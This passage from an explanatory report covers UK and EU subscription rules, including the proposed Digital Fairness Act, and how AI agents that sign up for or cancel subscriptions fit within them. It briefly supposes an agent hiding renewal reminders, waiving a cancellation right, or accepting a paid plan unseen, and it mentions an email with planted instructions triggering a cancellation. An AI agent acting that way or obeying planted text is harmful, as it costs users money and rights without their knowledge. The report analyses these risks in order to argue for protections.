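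Under the UK's new rules, customers who signed up online must be able to cancel online, and they get 14 days to change their minds at the start and again after a trial becomes a paid plan. Subscription Compass' *Subscription renewal reminder rules in the UK*, a commercial guide, explains that sellers must also send reminders tied to six-month periods, with an extra, earlier one for renewals of a year or more. A customer paying £15 a month could therefore pay about £90 between reminders.

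An agent can undo both protections by accident. It might file the reminder with the advertising when it sorts the inbox, or give up the first 14-day right while signing up. According to Subscription Compass' *Digital subscriptions and apps*, customers for digital content lose this right once supply begins if they have expressly agreed to an immediate start and acknowledged the consequence. An agent trying to sign up quickly might treat this consent as a routine step.

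In the European Union, the 14-day right to cancel an online order also covers most new subscriptions, and since June 2026 sellers have had to provide an online function for using it. Rules on later renewals vary by country. ECC-Net, a network of consumer advice centres, reports that French sellers must give notice one to three months before a renewal. Italian sellers must give written notice at least 30 days before, and customers who get no notice can cancel without penalty after the renewal.

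The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, would go further. A free trial could become a paid contract only after a reminder and the customer's active acceptance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that every online subscription would also need a termination button and that customers could insist on reaching a human. The proposal would ban ten dark patterns, including pre-ticked extras. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes these bans but argues that much of the rest of the proposal still leaves people to protect themselves from designs that companies have tested on them. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after becoming law, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

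### Cancelling through an agent

According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), Article 26 of the EU proposal covers companies that offer consumers software able to enter into contracts for them. On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria such as a price above a limit, or none, and could change that choice at any time. Whatever the choice, if the agent's maker was paid for proposing a contract, or there was any other conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation. An agent whose maker earned a commission on the photo editor therefore could not sign Maya up without asking her.

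The article is about making contracts, and it isn't clear how it fits with the rule on free trials. If Maya has told her agent that it needn't confirm anything, the agent might click "Yes, continue for $15" when her trial ends. The law would have required an active acceptance, but she still wouldn't know about the charge. According to the proposal's preamble, people keep their consumer rights even when they use a fully autonomous agent, so she might be able to withdraw from the contract. It would be simpler to require the user to personally accept the first charge after a trial.

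No rule in the three systems appears to deal specifically with an AI agent that cancels a subscription. The EU proposal defines automated systems broadly enough to include one, since cancelling has legal effects, but the choice about confirmation applies to new contracts. ROSCA requires sellers to provide a simple way to stop charges but doesn't specify whether a customer's software may use it. People can generally give notice through somebody else, so a company would have trouble arguing that a cancellation Maya asked for doesn't count just because software clicked the button.

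Companies have a legitimate reason to check who is asking. A former partner with a customer's password, or an email with planted instructions, could get her phone line cancelled. But a company that loses money on every cancellation also has a reason to make the check difficult, or to block agents on its cancellation page while allowing them at the checkout. New York's standard of equal ease would be a sensible basis for a rule on agents too. A seller that accepts an agent's sign-up would have to accept its cancellation on the same proof of authority.
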